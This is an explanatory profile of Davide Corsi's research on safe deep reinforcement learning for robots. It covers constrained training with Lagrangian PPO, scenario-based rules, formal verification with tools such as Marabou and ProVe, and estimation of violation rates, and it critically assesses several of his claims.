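# Davide Corsi on formal verification and safety of deep reinforcement learning

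## Davide Corsi's career and his case for checking agents after training

Davide Corsi is a computer scientist who works on the safety of robots controlled by neural networks. His field is deep reinforcement learning (DRL), which trains a neural network by trial and error. The network chooses actions, each result receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the reward. Such a network can steer a robot through a room or move a surgical instrument, but its behavior is hard to predict in situations that were rare in training. Corsi studies how engineers can address this problem before the robot operates near people, and how far they can replace testing with proof.

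Corsi studied at the University of Verona. He writes in his *Resume* that he started in DRL with his 2018 master's thesis, on a neural network controller for a Franka Emika robot arm. He then worked for a year on the hardware and software of small boats that monitor water quality. In October 2019 he began a doctorate under Alessandro Farinelli, which he completed in May 2023. From February 2022 until that summer he visited Guy Katz's group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Katz was the first author of Reluplex, an influential early tool for proving facts about neural networks. Corsi writes in his curriculum vitae that he used the visit to learn verification and combine it with his background in robotics.

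After some months as a postdoctoral researcher in Verona, Corsi moved in early 2024 to the Intelligent Dynamics Lab at the University of California, Irvine. Roy Fox, an assistant professor, founded the lab, according to UC Irvine's *Roy Fox* page. Corsi has since won an Outstanding Paper Award at the Reinforcement Learning Conference for work on underwater navigation, presumably the benchmark in *Aquatic Navigation* (2024), by Corsi, Camponogara and Farinelli. In November 2025 his home page still listed him as a postdoctoral researcher under Fox. The newest evidence is from June 2026, when *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, by Corsi, Kim and Fox, gave Irvine as their affiliation but no job titles. He was probably still there late that year, but his exact post is uncertain.

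Corsi has set out his views in technical writing: his doctoral thesis, more than twenty joint papers, his home page, and the abstract of his 2025 talk *Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A web search found no interviews, podcasts or posts in which he discusses wider AI risk. The closest is a remark at the start of the thesis, where he mentions Isaac Asimov's laws for robots and adds that today's machines are far from the scenarios in Asimov's stories.

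### Policies and the networks inside them

An agent in DRL works in a loop. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, and in DRL the policy is a neural network. Training tries to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In the main case study of his thesis, Corsi (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot. Its observation includes seven distance readings from a laser scanner, and its actions are to go forward, turn left or turn right. No engineer writes down what the robot should do when the third reading is 20 centimetres and the rest are clear. The answer depends on thousands of learned numbers.

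Those numbers are weights and biases. Each layer of the network multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, sums them, adds a bias, and passes each sum through an activation function. Corsi uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is $\max(0, x)$, so a positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. He chooses it partly because it is effective and quick to compute, and partly because it consists of two straight pieces. If each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the entire network becomes a linear formula, and mathematicians have long had good tools for linear formulas.

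### Turning a safety rule into a yes/no question

Testing a policy means running it many times and counting the accidents. A network can do well on a large test set and still react badly to an input that differs only slightly from those tested. Formal verification checks every input in a region at once.

A verification query has three parts: a trained network $N$, a precondition $P$ that picks out the inputs of interest, and a postcondition $Q$ on the outputs. The verifier searches for an input $x$ such that

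$$P(x) \land Q(N(x))$$

holds. The confusing part is that $Q$ usually describes the behaviour the engineer does *not* want. Take the rule "if an obstacle is close on the left, never turn left". Here $P$ restricts the left-hand readings to small distances, and $Q$ is the condition that the network picks the left turn. The answer SAT, short for satisfiable, means that such an input exists, so the network breaks the rule, and the verifier returns the input as a counterexample. UNSAT means that no input in the region breaks it. (Anyone who goes on to read the thesis should know that in its chapter on ProVe, his tool for measuring violations, Corsi uses the two labels the other way round.)

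*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) includes an example small enough to work by hand, a network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output. When the input is (1, 0), the second value contributes nothing, and the first reaches the hidden nodes through weights of 5 and −1, which gives (5, −1). The ReLUs keep the 5 and turn the −1 into 0. The final layer multiplies the 5 by −1, so the output is −5.

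Now suppose the output must be at least 0 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Then $P$ is that square of inputs and $Q$ is "the output is below 0". The point (1, 0) lies in the square and produces −5, so the answer is SAT and the network breaks the rule. This one input proves SAT, whereas proving UNSAT would have required an argument about the whole square. But SAT doesn't show whether the bad inputs fill a tiny corner of the square or most of it, which is why Marzari and colleagues went on to count them.

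A program can reason about a whole square of inputs by going through the states of the ReLUs. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the query becomes a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve exactly. The toy network has two ReLUs, so there are at most four cases, but this maximum doubles with every added ReLU. Two layers of 32 nodes, the size that Corsi and colleagues chose in 2026 for a network they deliberately kept small, allow $2^{64}$ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), this growth is one reason the straightforward approach does not scale to large networks.

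In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues reduced the number of cases to check by delaying the case splits. Their solver treats the values before and after a ReLU as separate variables, which can temporarily violate the ReLU function. It fixes these violations one by one and splits into cases only when the same repairs keep recurring. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier techniques allowed. Corsi calls the method a breakthrough.

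Other tools push ranges of values through the network. Suppose a node computes twice the first input minus the second, where the first input runs from 0 to 2 and the second from 1 to 5. The node's value then runs from −5 to 3, or from 0 to 3 after its ReLU. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range that contains every possible output. This range is often far too wide because the calculation ignores that nodes share inputs. It may combine the highest value of one node with the lowest value of its neighbour when no single input produces both.

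A verifier is sound if the rule holds whenever the verifier certifies a network. It is complete if, given enough time, it can certify every network for which the rule holds. Plain range propagation is sound but incomplete, since a loose range can keep it from certifying a safe network. Reluplex is both sound and complete, but it takes longer to run. Long running times are hard to avoid because the verification problem is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but with every known algorithm, finding one or ruling all of them out can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. In 2026 Corsi and colleagues still describe existing verifiers as practical only for relatively small networks.

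### Why Corsi divides the requirements in two

If verification is this expensive, an engineer would naturally prefer to train the agent to be safe in the first place. The simplest way is to put everything into the reward:

$$R(x) = r(x) + \sum_n \alpha_n j_n(x)$$

Here $r$ rewards the main task, each $j_n$ is a penalty for breaking one further requirement, and $\alpha_n$ sets that penalty's weight. Corsi associates this approach with the slogan "reward is enough", which he takes from Silver and colleagues (2021) and says a significant part of the research community accepts. He grants that the slogan is true in theory, but he sees problems when an actual training algorithm has to satisfy a long list of requirements through one number.

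He relies on other researchers' experiments here. By his account, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that even leading algorithms struggled once the reward had to enforce more than three behavioural requirements. Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) found that agents ignored a penalty that was too small and performed poorly under one that was too large, and that the right balance became harder to find as requirements were added. Kamran and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the weight $\alpha_n$ has no natural meaning or upper limit, so users have little guidance in setting it.

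This evidence is suggestive but somewhat thin given how much the argument relies on it. Roy and colleagues worked on game development, which Corsi describes later in the thesis as a domain with very different challenges. His own alternative, training under explicit limits on how often the agent may break a rule, had handled only one to three constraints at that point, and he left longer lists to future work. So the thesis does not establish that his method copes better where the reward-only approach fails. The point about meaning seems stronger, because an engineer can understand and defend "Break this rule in at most 5 percent of steps" in a way they can't with a penalty weight of 0.3.

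Another option is to block unsafe actions outright while the agent learns. This guarantees compliance, but Corsi thinks it defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let an agent discover strategies its designers did not think of. He cites work in which restricted exploration led to clearly worse policies and an over-cautious agent learned to prefer not acting at all.

He then argues more generally that training cannot be expected to produce a "zero-cost" policy, his term for one that never violates a requirement. DRL improves a policy in small numerical steps towards a local optimum, so it ends with an approximation of the best policy, and Corsi concludes that an approximation cannot ensure full compliance with the rules. He cites Ray and colleagues (2019), who found that state-of-the-art algorithms did not always satisfy their constraints on complex tasks.

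The claim is too strong if taken literally, because a policy can be mediocre at its task and still obey a rule everywhere. For example, a robot that never moves never hits anything. Corsi's own plan depends on some trained policies obeying the rule everywhere, since he expects that at least one of many trained networks with no violations in testing will pass a formal check. It is defensible to say only that training cannot certify its result, because even when it produces a safe policy, the training record does not prove the policy is safe.

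Corsi also argues that many requirements should allow exceptions. In his example, an agent driving a race car should usually follow the ideal racing line, but has to leave it to overtake or when the track is wet. He calls such requirements soft constraints and handles them during training. At each step, the system records a 1 if the agent breaks the rule and a 0 if it doesn't. The average over an episode estimates the probability of a violation, which training tries to keep below a chosen threshold.

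By contrast, an agent must never drive straight into an obstacle, even while overtaking. Corsi calls such requirements hard constraints and checks them formally between training and deployment, rather than including them in training. He compares the two stages to a human education. A learner may sometimes ignore advice from a parent or coach, but nobody may drive without a licence or practise medicine without a degree, however good the coaching was.

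The comparison undersells verification in one respect, because a driving examiner sees perhaps half an hour of traffic, while an UNSAT answer covers every input in the stated region. But the examiner watches the car on the road, and a basic query concerns only the network. Stefan Mitsch of DePaul University raises this objection in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Reinforcement Learning*. He argues that guarantees for an autonomous system depend on how the network interacts with other components and with its surroundings, so analysing the network in isolation cannot supply them. Corsi had already begun to address this in his thesis, where one chapter extends queries to sequences of actions, which can catch a robot that would turn in circles forever. He and his collaborators had to write down by hand how the sensor readings change from one step to the next.

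He has kept to the main argument since. In the 2025 talk he again paired constrained training with formal guarantees, and a year later Corsi and colleagues argued against relying on tests, writing that "empirical safety is not a certificate". They argue that for systems that must work 99.999 percent of the time, testing would take too many trials to be feasible, and failures may still occur in conditions nobody tested. By then they wanted to verify only a small safety module attached to a much larger model, with a run-time shield as the fallback.

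Corsi's argument applies to uses of DRL where a mistake can injure someone or destroy expensive equipment. An aircraft with a critical fault should land as soon as it can instead of continuing to its destination. In surgery, where the patient often cannot react to a robot's error, Corsi would accept a controller that fails to finish the operation if that keeps the patient unharmed. He says the argument is weaker for chess, Go and Atari games, where winning or scoring is the only goal and people want the program to find strategies that no human would have suggested.

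## Training an agent to follow safety rules

To train a robot to follow a rule, an engineer can subtract a penalty from the reward each time the robot breaks it, or count the violations separately and set a limit on them. Yerushalmi and colleagues found that the size of a penalty is hard to choose, because the agent weighs it against everything else that earns reward. A penalty of 0.1 won't deter a robot from a forbidden shortcut that gains it 0.3, but if the penalty is very large, an untrained robot may learn to stand still before it finds the target.

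Corsi compared three penalties in his thesis, using the TurtleBot and two rules against wasteful turning. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot reached its targets as often as with his own method and obeyed the first rule about as well, but it broke the second too often. With a penalty of 1.0, it obeyed the second rule but reached its targets much less often, and 1.5 was no better. Some value between 0.1 and 1.0 might have worked for both rules.

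### Replacing the penalty with a limit

The alternative is to keep two scores, a reward for doing the task and a cost for breaking the rule. Training then has to solve

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is its expected cost, and $d$ is a limit that the engineer chooses. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's loop of states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) With several rules, each has its own cost and limit.

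Corsi folds the limit into a single formula, a technique known as Lagrangian relaxation:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is never negative. It works like a penalty, except that training adjusts its size by repeating these steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average reward and cost.
2. Move $\lambda$ in the direction that lowers $L$, by adding a small multiple of $J_C - d$. So $\lambda$ rises while the agent is over the limit and falls towards zero while it is under.
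3. Change the policy in the direction that raises $J_r - \lambda J_C$. The remaining term, $\lambda d$, doesn't depend on the policy and drops out.

For example, suppose the limit $d$ is 0.05, meaning the robot may break the rule in at most 5 percent of steps, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. If the robot breaks the rule in 13 percent of steps, then $J_C - d$ is 0.08, and with a step size of 1, $\lambda$ rises to 0.28. If the violation rate then drops to 3 percent, $\lambda$ falls to 0.26. Once $\lambda$ reaches zero, the agent is trained only to maximize reward until the violation rate exceeds the limit again.

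The third step can use any algorithm that improves a policy by following a gradient. Corsi uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each new policy close to the previous one. The combination of PPO and the Lagrangian method is called Lagrangian PPO.

Adjusting the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training is unstable in practice. An untrained agent breaks the rules constantly, so $\lambda$ can grow quickly, and training then minimises rule violations and neglects the task. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) made several changes to prevent this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*. They start $\lambda$ at zero, update it at a tenth of the policy's learning rate, and begin updating it only once the robot has succeeded in more than 60 percent of its last 100 episodes. They also give the reward its own weight, scale all the weights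 to add up to 1, and cap the combined weight of the rules at one half.

Because of the cap, one unit of cost can never count for more than one unit of reward, so an agent that gains more than that by breaking a rule has no reason to stop, however low the limit. This may be why the improved algorithm stayed over the limit in one of the three tasks Corsi tried from Bullet Safety Gym, a public set of simulated robots. It met the limit in the other two, although in one of them plain PPO earned much more reward. He also compared it with three other constrained methods on eight tasks from a similar suite, and it did better overall. With a simulated "ant" robot, it earned less reward than some of the others but was the only method to meet the limit.

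Corsi concedes that the cap and the delayed start add two settings to tune. He found them easy to set in his experiments, but the right cap depends on the relative scale of reward and cost, and penalties were awkward for much the same reason.

### Writing the rules as scenarios

The simplest cost function marks certain states as forbidden, such as an area of the floor, but it can't express a rule about the order of moves. For such rules, Corsi used scenario-based programming, which David Harel of the Weizmann Institute helped create. Corsi worked with Harel, Raz Yerushalmi, Guy Amir and Guy Katz to bring it into training.

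In this style of programming, an engineer writes many small programs called scenarios, each of which describes one thing the system should or shouldn't do. At every step, each scenario lists which events it requests, which it waits for and which it blocks. The system then triggers an event that at least one scenario requests and none blocks. In a standard example, one scenario adds three doses of hot water to a tank and another adds three doses of cold. A third keeps the temperature steady by blocking a second hot dose until a cold one has followed. The engineer can add this third scenario without rewriting the other two.

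For the TurtleBot, each move counts as an event, and Corsi and colleagues wrote scenarios to block three habits they had noticed in successful agents:

- **Back-and-forth rotation.** After a left turn, the scenario blocks a right turn until the robot has moved forward, and the reverse.
- **Turns over 180°.** Each turning move rotates the robot by 30°, so the scenario counts consecutive turns in one direction. A seventh would exceed the limit.
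- **Turning when the way is clear.** If the target lies straight ahead with nothing in between, the scenario blocks both turns.

During training, the robot still carries out blocked moves so that the agent stays free to explore, but each step with a blocked move has a cost of 1 instead of 0. The limit $d$ applies to the average of these costs, so a value of 0.05 allows violations in 5 percent of steps.

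Rules about sequences cause a problem for the critic, a second network that estimates future rewards and costs during training. The robot may be in the same position after three left turns or after seven, but only the seventh turn incurs a cost, and the critic can't distinguish the two cases. Corsi therefore proposes giving the critic the scenario's internal state, such as the number of turns so far. The policy doesn't receive this information, so the robot doesn't have to run the scenarios after deployment.

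All three rules save time and energy. None prevents collisions, which the reward penalised separately. The rules are examples of Corsi's soft constraints, so the experiment tests whether agents can learn rules of behaviour, but provides less evidence about rules that protect people.

In simulation, agents trained with plain PPO reached the target in about 87 percent of episodes and broke the three rules about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode. When training included all three rules, success rose to about 95 percent and the violations almost disappeared. Constraints usually reduce performance somewhat, so the higher success rate is surprising. Corsi and colleagues suggest that the expert knowledge in the rules guided training towards better policies. Standard Lagrangian PPO also reduced the violations but never reached a high success rate, so the changes to the algorithm also seem to have helped.

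They then took 60 policies of each kind, all with success rates of at least 85 percent, and used Marabou, a verifier from Katz's group, to check them against each rule. They stopped any query that had no answer after 36 hours.

| Rule | Training | Breaks the rule (SAT) | Proved to obey it (UNSAT) | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No back-and-forth rotation | Plain PPO | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | With rules | 22 | 38 | 0 |
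| No turn over 180° | Plain PPO | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| | With rules | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| No turning when clear | Plain PPO | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | With rules | 9 | 34 | 17 |

The difference is large and hard to attribute to chance. But the verifier still found a back-and-forth violation in 22 of the 60 rule-trained policies, even though such violations had almost vanished in simulation. It found no rule-trained policy that turned too far, but 19 of the checks for that rule, almost a third, timed out without an answer. The counts are separate for each rule, so at most 34 policies can have passed all three checks.

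### Searching for safer policies without a limit

Corsi had also worked on a method that sets no limit. *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2022) argues that constraints restrict exploration and can leave an agent with a poor policy, so it uses an evolutionary search to find safer policies. This method, Safety-Oriented Search, runs alongside ordinary training and records the unsafe states the agent has visited.

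At regular intervals, the search makes several copies of the policy and adds random noise to their weights. Weights that strongly affect the agent's actions in the recorded unsafe states receive less noise. The copies therefore try somewhat different actions near danger without losing the skills the agent already has. The search tests each copy in trial episodes and discards any copy with a lower reward or a higher cost than the original.

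Of the remaining copies, the method picks the one that least often violates a few written properties, such as "if a hazard is too close in front, turn or move backward". If it picks a mutated copy, that copy replaces the agent and training continues.

This last choice depends on the violation rate, the share of a property's input region in which the network violates the property. Computing it with a formal verifier would have lengthened a training run from a couple of hours to more than 48. Marchesini and his co-authors instead estimated it by passing sampled inputs through the network, which was over 73 times faster and differed from the formal result by less than 0.5 percent. Sampling lacks the formal verifier's guarantee, but the search only uses the estimates to rank candidates.

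They tested the method on six tasks in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move among hazards, with ten runs for each method. It earned about as much reward as plain PPO, and its safety cost was about as low as Lagrangian PPO's. The Lagrangian agents often stood still or drove in circles for entire epochs to avoid collisions. When the researchers replaced the targeted noise with ordinary random noise, the agents earned less reward than plain PPO and incurred more safety cost, so the record of unsafe states improved the results.

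For this comparison, Marchesini and colleagues set the limit for the constrained methods at the level of violations their own search had reached. That makes the rewards comparable, but a weakness of the search is that users can't specify how frequent violations should be. The Lagrangian PPO in the comparison also lacked the stabilising changes that Corsi and his co-authors published later that year. In his thesis, Corsi favours the Lagrangian approach. He calls the evolutionary method promising but objects that it is hard to explain and doesn't guarantee convergence or safety.

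Marchesini went on in a different direction with other co-authors. In Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, the sampled violation rate itself becomes a penalty in the reward. Corsi is not an author, although they build on his violation rate and use ProVe to check their results. (Nor is he an author of a related paper on collecting safety properties during training, which the reference list of *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) gives as the work of Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli.)

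When the robot enters a risky state, Marchesini and colleagues' algorithm samples similar states and penalises the policy according to how often it would choose the dangerous action there, so the robot can learn that a whole area is dangerous without crashing in every part of it. In an unfamiliar test arena, agents trained this way reached 7.7 goals on average at a cost of 17.9. Standard Lagrangian PPO reached only 2.5 goals at a similar cost of 18.2, while plain PPO reached 10 at a cost of 52. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that an informative penalty can work better than a constraint. This seriously challenges Corsi's preference for constraints but doesn't settle the question, because they compared their method with the standard Lagrangian algorithm and not with his version.

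### Two benchmarks on water

*Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2021) presents a boat simulator modelled on the water-monitoring drones of the European INTCATCH project. Unlike a TurtleBot on a laboratory floor, a boat drifts, and waves can change the effect of a motor command. The boat has to reach random targets without a map, using 15 laser readings and the direction and distance of the target.

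They trained agents with PPO and with Rainbow, an algorithm that estimates the value of each available action. They also combined each algorithm with evolution, using both an earlier method and a new one. The new method periodically tests five mutated copies of the agent. If the best copy beats the agent, the agent's new weights are a mix of 60 percent its own and 40 percent the copy's.

| Base algorithm | Alone | Earlier evolutionary version | New version |
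|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | about 70% | about 90% | about 95% |
| PPO | 60% | 80% | about 95% |

Marchesini and colleagues also measured safety by how often the best agents broke three properties about nearby obstacles. For the property "if an obstacle is near on the left, go straight or turn right", the Rainbow-based agents had a violation rate of 9.3 percent in one training run and zero in another. The corresponding PPO-based agents had a rate of 1.3 percent in all three runs. When obstacles were near on both sides, every group of agents averaged at least 3 percent. Agents with similar success rates could differ greatly in safety, and the difference did not show in their reward.

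The 2024 benchmark by Corsi and colleagues adds underwater caves with currents. To show the effect of the water, they steered a vehicle safely through a cave with no water forces, then repeated the same commands with a current. On the second run, the vehicle hit the walls three times. A learning agent has to correct for drift from the current using 28 distance sensors and no map.

They trained it with PPO in three stages, first in a wide cave with still water, then in a narrower one with half-strength currents, and finally with the currents at full strength. This barely improved the reward compared with training on the whole task at once, but it clearly reduced collisions.

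For safety, Corsi and colleagues went back to penalties and left constrained training for later work. The basic reward gave 500 for reaching the exit and subtracted 0.01 for a collision, the same as for one time step, which shows how hard such numbers are to interpret. A further penalty of up to 0.6 per step for coming close to the walls reduced collisions and kept the vehicle further from the rock, but did not eliminate unsafe behaviour. The final test used a model of Porth yr Ogof, a real cave in Wales, and counted a single collision as complete failure. The agent could explore the whole cave, but they still describe safety and generalisation in these tasks as an open problem. They present the results as graphs, without stating exact success rates.

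### When the average hides the worst runs

In his thesis, Corsi acknowledges an objection to his own method, which is that limiting the average cost is much less strict than counting a single collision as failure. He takes the objection from Yang and colleagues (2022), who call it optimistic to treat a constraint as satisfied once the expected cost is just below the limit. Suppose a robot makes 100 runs of equal length and may break a rule in at most 5 percent of steps on average. If it never breaks the rule in 95 runs but breaks it at every step in the other five, the average is exactly 5 percent, so the policy still meets the limit.

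A stricter approach limits the conditional value-at-risk of violations, which is their average frequency over a chosen share of the worst runs. In this example, the worst ten runs average 50 percent, so a 5 percent limit on them would reject the policy. Corsi suggests ranking the requirements, with stricter tolerances for the most dangerous actions and looser ones for matters of behaviour. He left this to future work. Limiting the conditional value-at-risk would probably slow training, since the algorithm would have to learn from the few bad runs, which become rarer as the agent improves.

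## Measuring how much of an agent's input space is unsafe

Corsi and his co-authors checked 60 policies trained with plain PPO for back-and-forth rotation. The verifier returned SAT for every one, meaning that each policy can break the rule against it, so an engineer who has to choose one can't tell from this result which breaks the rule least.

Few trained networks fully obey robot safety rules such as "If an obstacle is close on the right, never turn right", which applies to every target position and every reading of the other sensors. In their 2021 paper *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli therefore proposed measuring the violation rate, the unsafe share of the input region a rule covers. They built ProVe (short for Property Verifier) to compute it.

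### How ProVe computes the violation rate

ProVe pushes ranges of values through the network. Earlier tools of this kind checked whether a single output stayed within fixed limits, but a policy gives each action a score and picks the highest, so ProVe has to compare outputs with each other. It works as follows:

1. Describe the input region as a box, with one interval per input. In one example, the distance on the right runs from 0 to 0.07 metres, because 0.07 is the shortest distance at which the robot can still turn away at full speed.
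2. Push the box through the network to get a range of possible scores for each action.
3. If the forbidden action's highest score is below another action's lowest score, mark the box as safe. If its lowest score is above every other action's highest score, mark the box as unsafe.
4. If the ranges overlap, cut the box in half along one input and repeat the test on each half.
5. Stop cutting at a chosen precision ε. Add up the volume of the unsafe boxes and divide it by the volume of the original box.

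Suppose a policy has one input $x$ between 0 and 1. The forbidden turn scores $x$, and going straight always scores 0.7. The turn's score ranges from 0 to 1 over the whole region, so the test is inconclusive. The first cut shows that the half from 0 to 0.5 is safe. The second shows that the quarter from 0.75 to 1 is unsafe, and the third shows that the inputs from 0.5 to 0.625 are safe. The violation rate must now be between 25 and 37.5 percent, and further cuts narrow this range around the true value of 30 percent. In a real network, cutting also makes the score ranges more accurate, because range propagation has less error on smaller boxes.

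The precision ε keeps the cutting from going on forever. For the TurtleBot, Corsi and his co-authors set it to the precision of the laser scanner, because the robot can't perceive smaller differences. Even so, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In steps of 0.01, two inputs between 0 and 1 give 10,201 points, while the twelve inputs of their TurtleBot network would give more than $10^{24}$. ProVe handles this partly by storing the boxes as rows of a matrix, so a graphics card can cut and test many at once.

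On 15 standard properties of the aircraft system ACAS Xu, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total and Neurify, an earlier range-based verifier, took 25,527. ProVe was about 22 times faster overall, but most of the difference came from one property, which took Neurify 19,352 seconds and ProVe 340. Without that property, ProVe was about 7.5 times faster. It was slower on four of the 15 properties, which Corsi and colleagues attribute to the time spent loading data onto the graphics card.

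### Violation rates and dangerous decisions

Corsi and his co-authors then tested whether the violation rate is related to accidents. They trained many networks on an aircraft collision-avoidance task and picked six that all earned the maximum reward but had very different violation rates. They used only two rules, "if an intruder is close on the left, never turn left" and its mirror image. Their "collision" rate is the share of dangerous situations in a public dataset where the network's action differed from the correct one. It was not measured in simulated flights.

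| Violation rate | "Collision" rate |
|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

The two measures ranked the networks in the same order, although their rewards did not distinguish them. A seventh network that satisfied all 15 standard properties scored 0.56 percent, barely better than the one that broke the two simple rules 5 percent of the time. The sample was small, with six networks chosen for their spread, but the result supports using the violation rate to rank policies.

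They also tracked the rate while training a TurtleBot and a robot arm. Early on the agents were surprisingly safe, because they had not learned the task and mostly stayed still. Safety then improved along with the success rate. Late in training the success rate stayed high, but safety became unstable and fell overall. Corsi and colleagues explain that the agents had begun to learn shorter, riskier paths to earn more reward. An engineer who keeps the last policy may therefore miss a safer one from earlier in the run.

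### Why the rate does not bound the probability of failure

Corsi and colleagues call the violation rate "an upper bound for the actual probability of failure", and Corsi repeated the claim in his thesis two years later. The evidence is a plot from CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. It shows that over 10,000 episodes, the agent rarely reached the states in which it broke the rule.

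That is true of this agent, but not in general. The violation rate measures volume, so it counts every input equally, while a robot encounters some inputs constantly and others never. Suppose the input space is divided into 100 equal boxes and a policy breaks a rule everywhere in just one of them, giving a violation rate of 1 percent. If the robot works in a narrow corridor and spends 30 percent of its steps in that box, it breaks the rule on all of those steps. Even if it visited all the boxes equally, the risk would be 1 percent per step, so the chance of at least one violation over 100 independent steps would be about 63 percent.

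The violation rate equals the probability of a violation only when inputs are uniformly distributed over the region. In practice it may often overstate the risk, since training corrects mistakes in the states an agent visits most. But an agent can learn a route that passes through a small unsafe area, and the late drop in safety suggests that reward sometimes pushes agents towards such routes.

Other researchers start from a stated distribution of inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), for example, bounds the probability that a network is safe under such a distribution. This probability is more useful, but the engineer has to know how often each input will occur, which depends on both the building and the policy.

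### Counting every violation

In 2023 Marzari and colleagues restated the measurement as a counting problem, which they named #DNN-Verification. For a query with network $N$, precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$, the task is to find the size of the set

$$\Gamma = \{x \mid P(x) \land Q(N(x))\}$$

The violation rate is the number of unsafe inputs that satisfy $P$ divided by the number of all inputs that satisfy $P$. Rounding the inputs to a grid keeps both numbers finite.

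The algorithm can count violations using any sound and complete yes/no verifier. It first looks for a violation in the box, and if there is none, the box contributes zero. Otherwise it looks for an input that obeys the rule. If none exists, every point in the box is a violation. If the box holds both kinds of input, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats these steps on each half.

The toy network from the first section should never have a negative output. A grid over its inputs with steps of 0.01 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The algorithm counts 8,951 violations, a rate of 87.7 percent, so the counterexample (1, 0) was typical.

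Counting violations exactly is very hard in general. Finding one is already NP-complete, and Marzari and colleagues proved that counting them all is #P-complete. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions exist instead of whether there is one. A fast algorithm for a #P-complete problem would solve every problem in #P quickly, and every NP problem too, because the number of solutions shows whether any exist.

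The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of making a logical formula true when each of its clauses joins three statements with "or". Katz and colleagues had shown how to turn such a formula into a ReLU network. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes a clause as

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

which is 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds up the clauses, so a formula with $n$ clauses is true exactly when the output is $n$. If the property treats that output as the violation, every solution of the formula matches exactly one violating input. The two counts are therefore equal, and Leslie Valiant had already shown in 1979 that counting the solutions of 3-SAT is #P-complete.

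### Estimating the count with coin flips

For larger networks, Marzari and colleagues wrote CountingProVe, which counts the violations in one small box and scales the result up. One run goes like this:

1. Sample random inputs from the box and keep those that break the rule.
2. Cut the box at the median of these violations along one input, so that about half of them fall on each side.
3. Flip a coin to choose a side, and discard the other.
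4. Repeat until the box is small enough for an exact count.
5. After $s$ cuts, multiply the count by $2^s$, because each cut removed about half of the violations. Then divide by $2^\beta$, a small safety margin, and by the number of points in the original region.

CountingProVe repeats this $t$ times and reports the smallest result as a lower bound on the violation rate.

The bound is reliable even if the cuts are bad, because a given violation survives each coin flip with probability 1/2 wherever the cut falls. It therefore survives $s$ flips with probability $2^{-s}$. Multiplying by $2^s$ cancels this exactly, and the average result of a run is $2^{-\beta}$ times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches $k$ times its average with probability at most $1/k$, so a run's result exceeds the true rate with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. The final bound is the smallest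 of $t$ results, so it is too high only if all of them are, which happens with probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$.

Marzari and colleagues use $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, so $\beta t = 7$ and the bound holds with probability at least $1 - 2^{-7}$, or about 99.2 percent. Repetition provides nearly all of this confidence, because the proof allows the result of any single run to be too high with a probability of up to 98.6 percent. With $\beta = 1.5$ and only five runs, the formal confidence is as high, but in one test the interval ran from 19 to 84 percent when the true rate was 55 percent.

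For an upper bound, they run the same algorithm on the inputs that obey the rule and subtract the result from 1. They then state that both bounds hold together with the same probability as each alone, which does not follow from their proofs. Each bound may have a 0.78 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong may be 1.56 percent. That puts the confidence in the interval at 98.4 percent, slightly less than the 99 percent they report. The error is easy to fix, because 400 runs per bound instead of 350 would raise the confidence to 99.2 percent.

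| Network | Exact count | CountingProVe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 3.3 to 3.9 hours | 34 to 45 minutes |
| 5 inputs | no answer after 24 hours | about 2 hours |
| 10 inputs | no answer after 24 hours | 5 hours |
| ACAS Xu (5 inputs, larger network) | no answer after 24 hours | about 4 hours |

The intervals were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points wide. For one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe placed the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 percent. But for a network that never violates the property, it could only show that the rate was at most 2.54 percent, so it can't replace a proof of safety.

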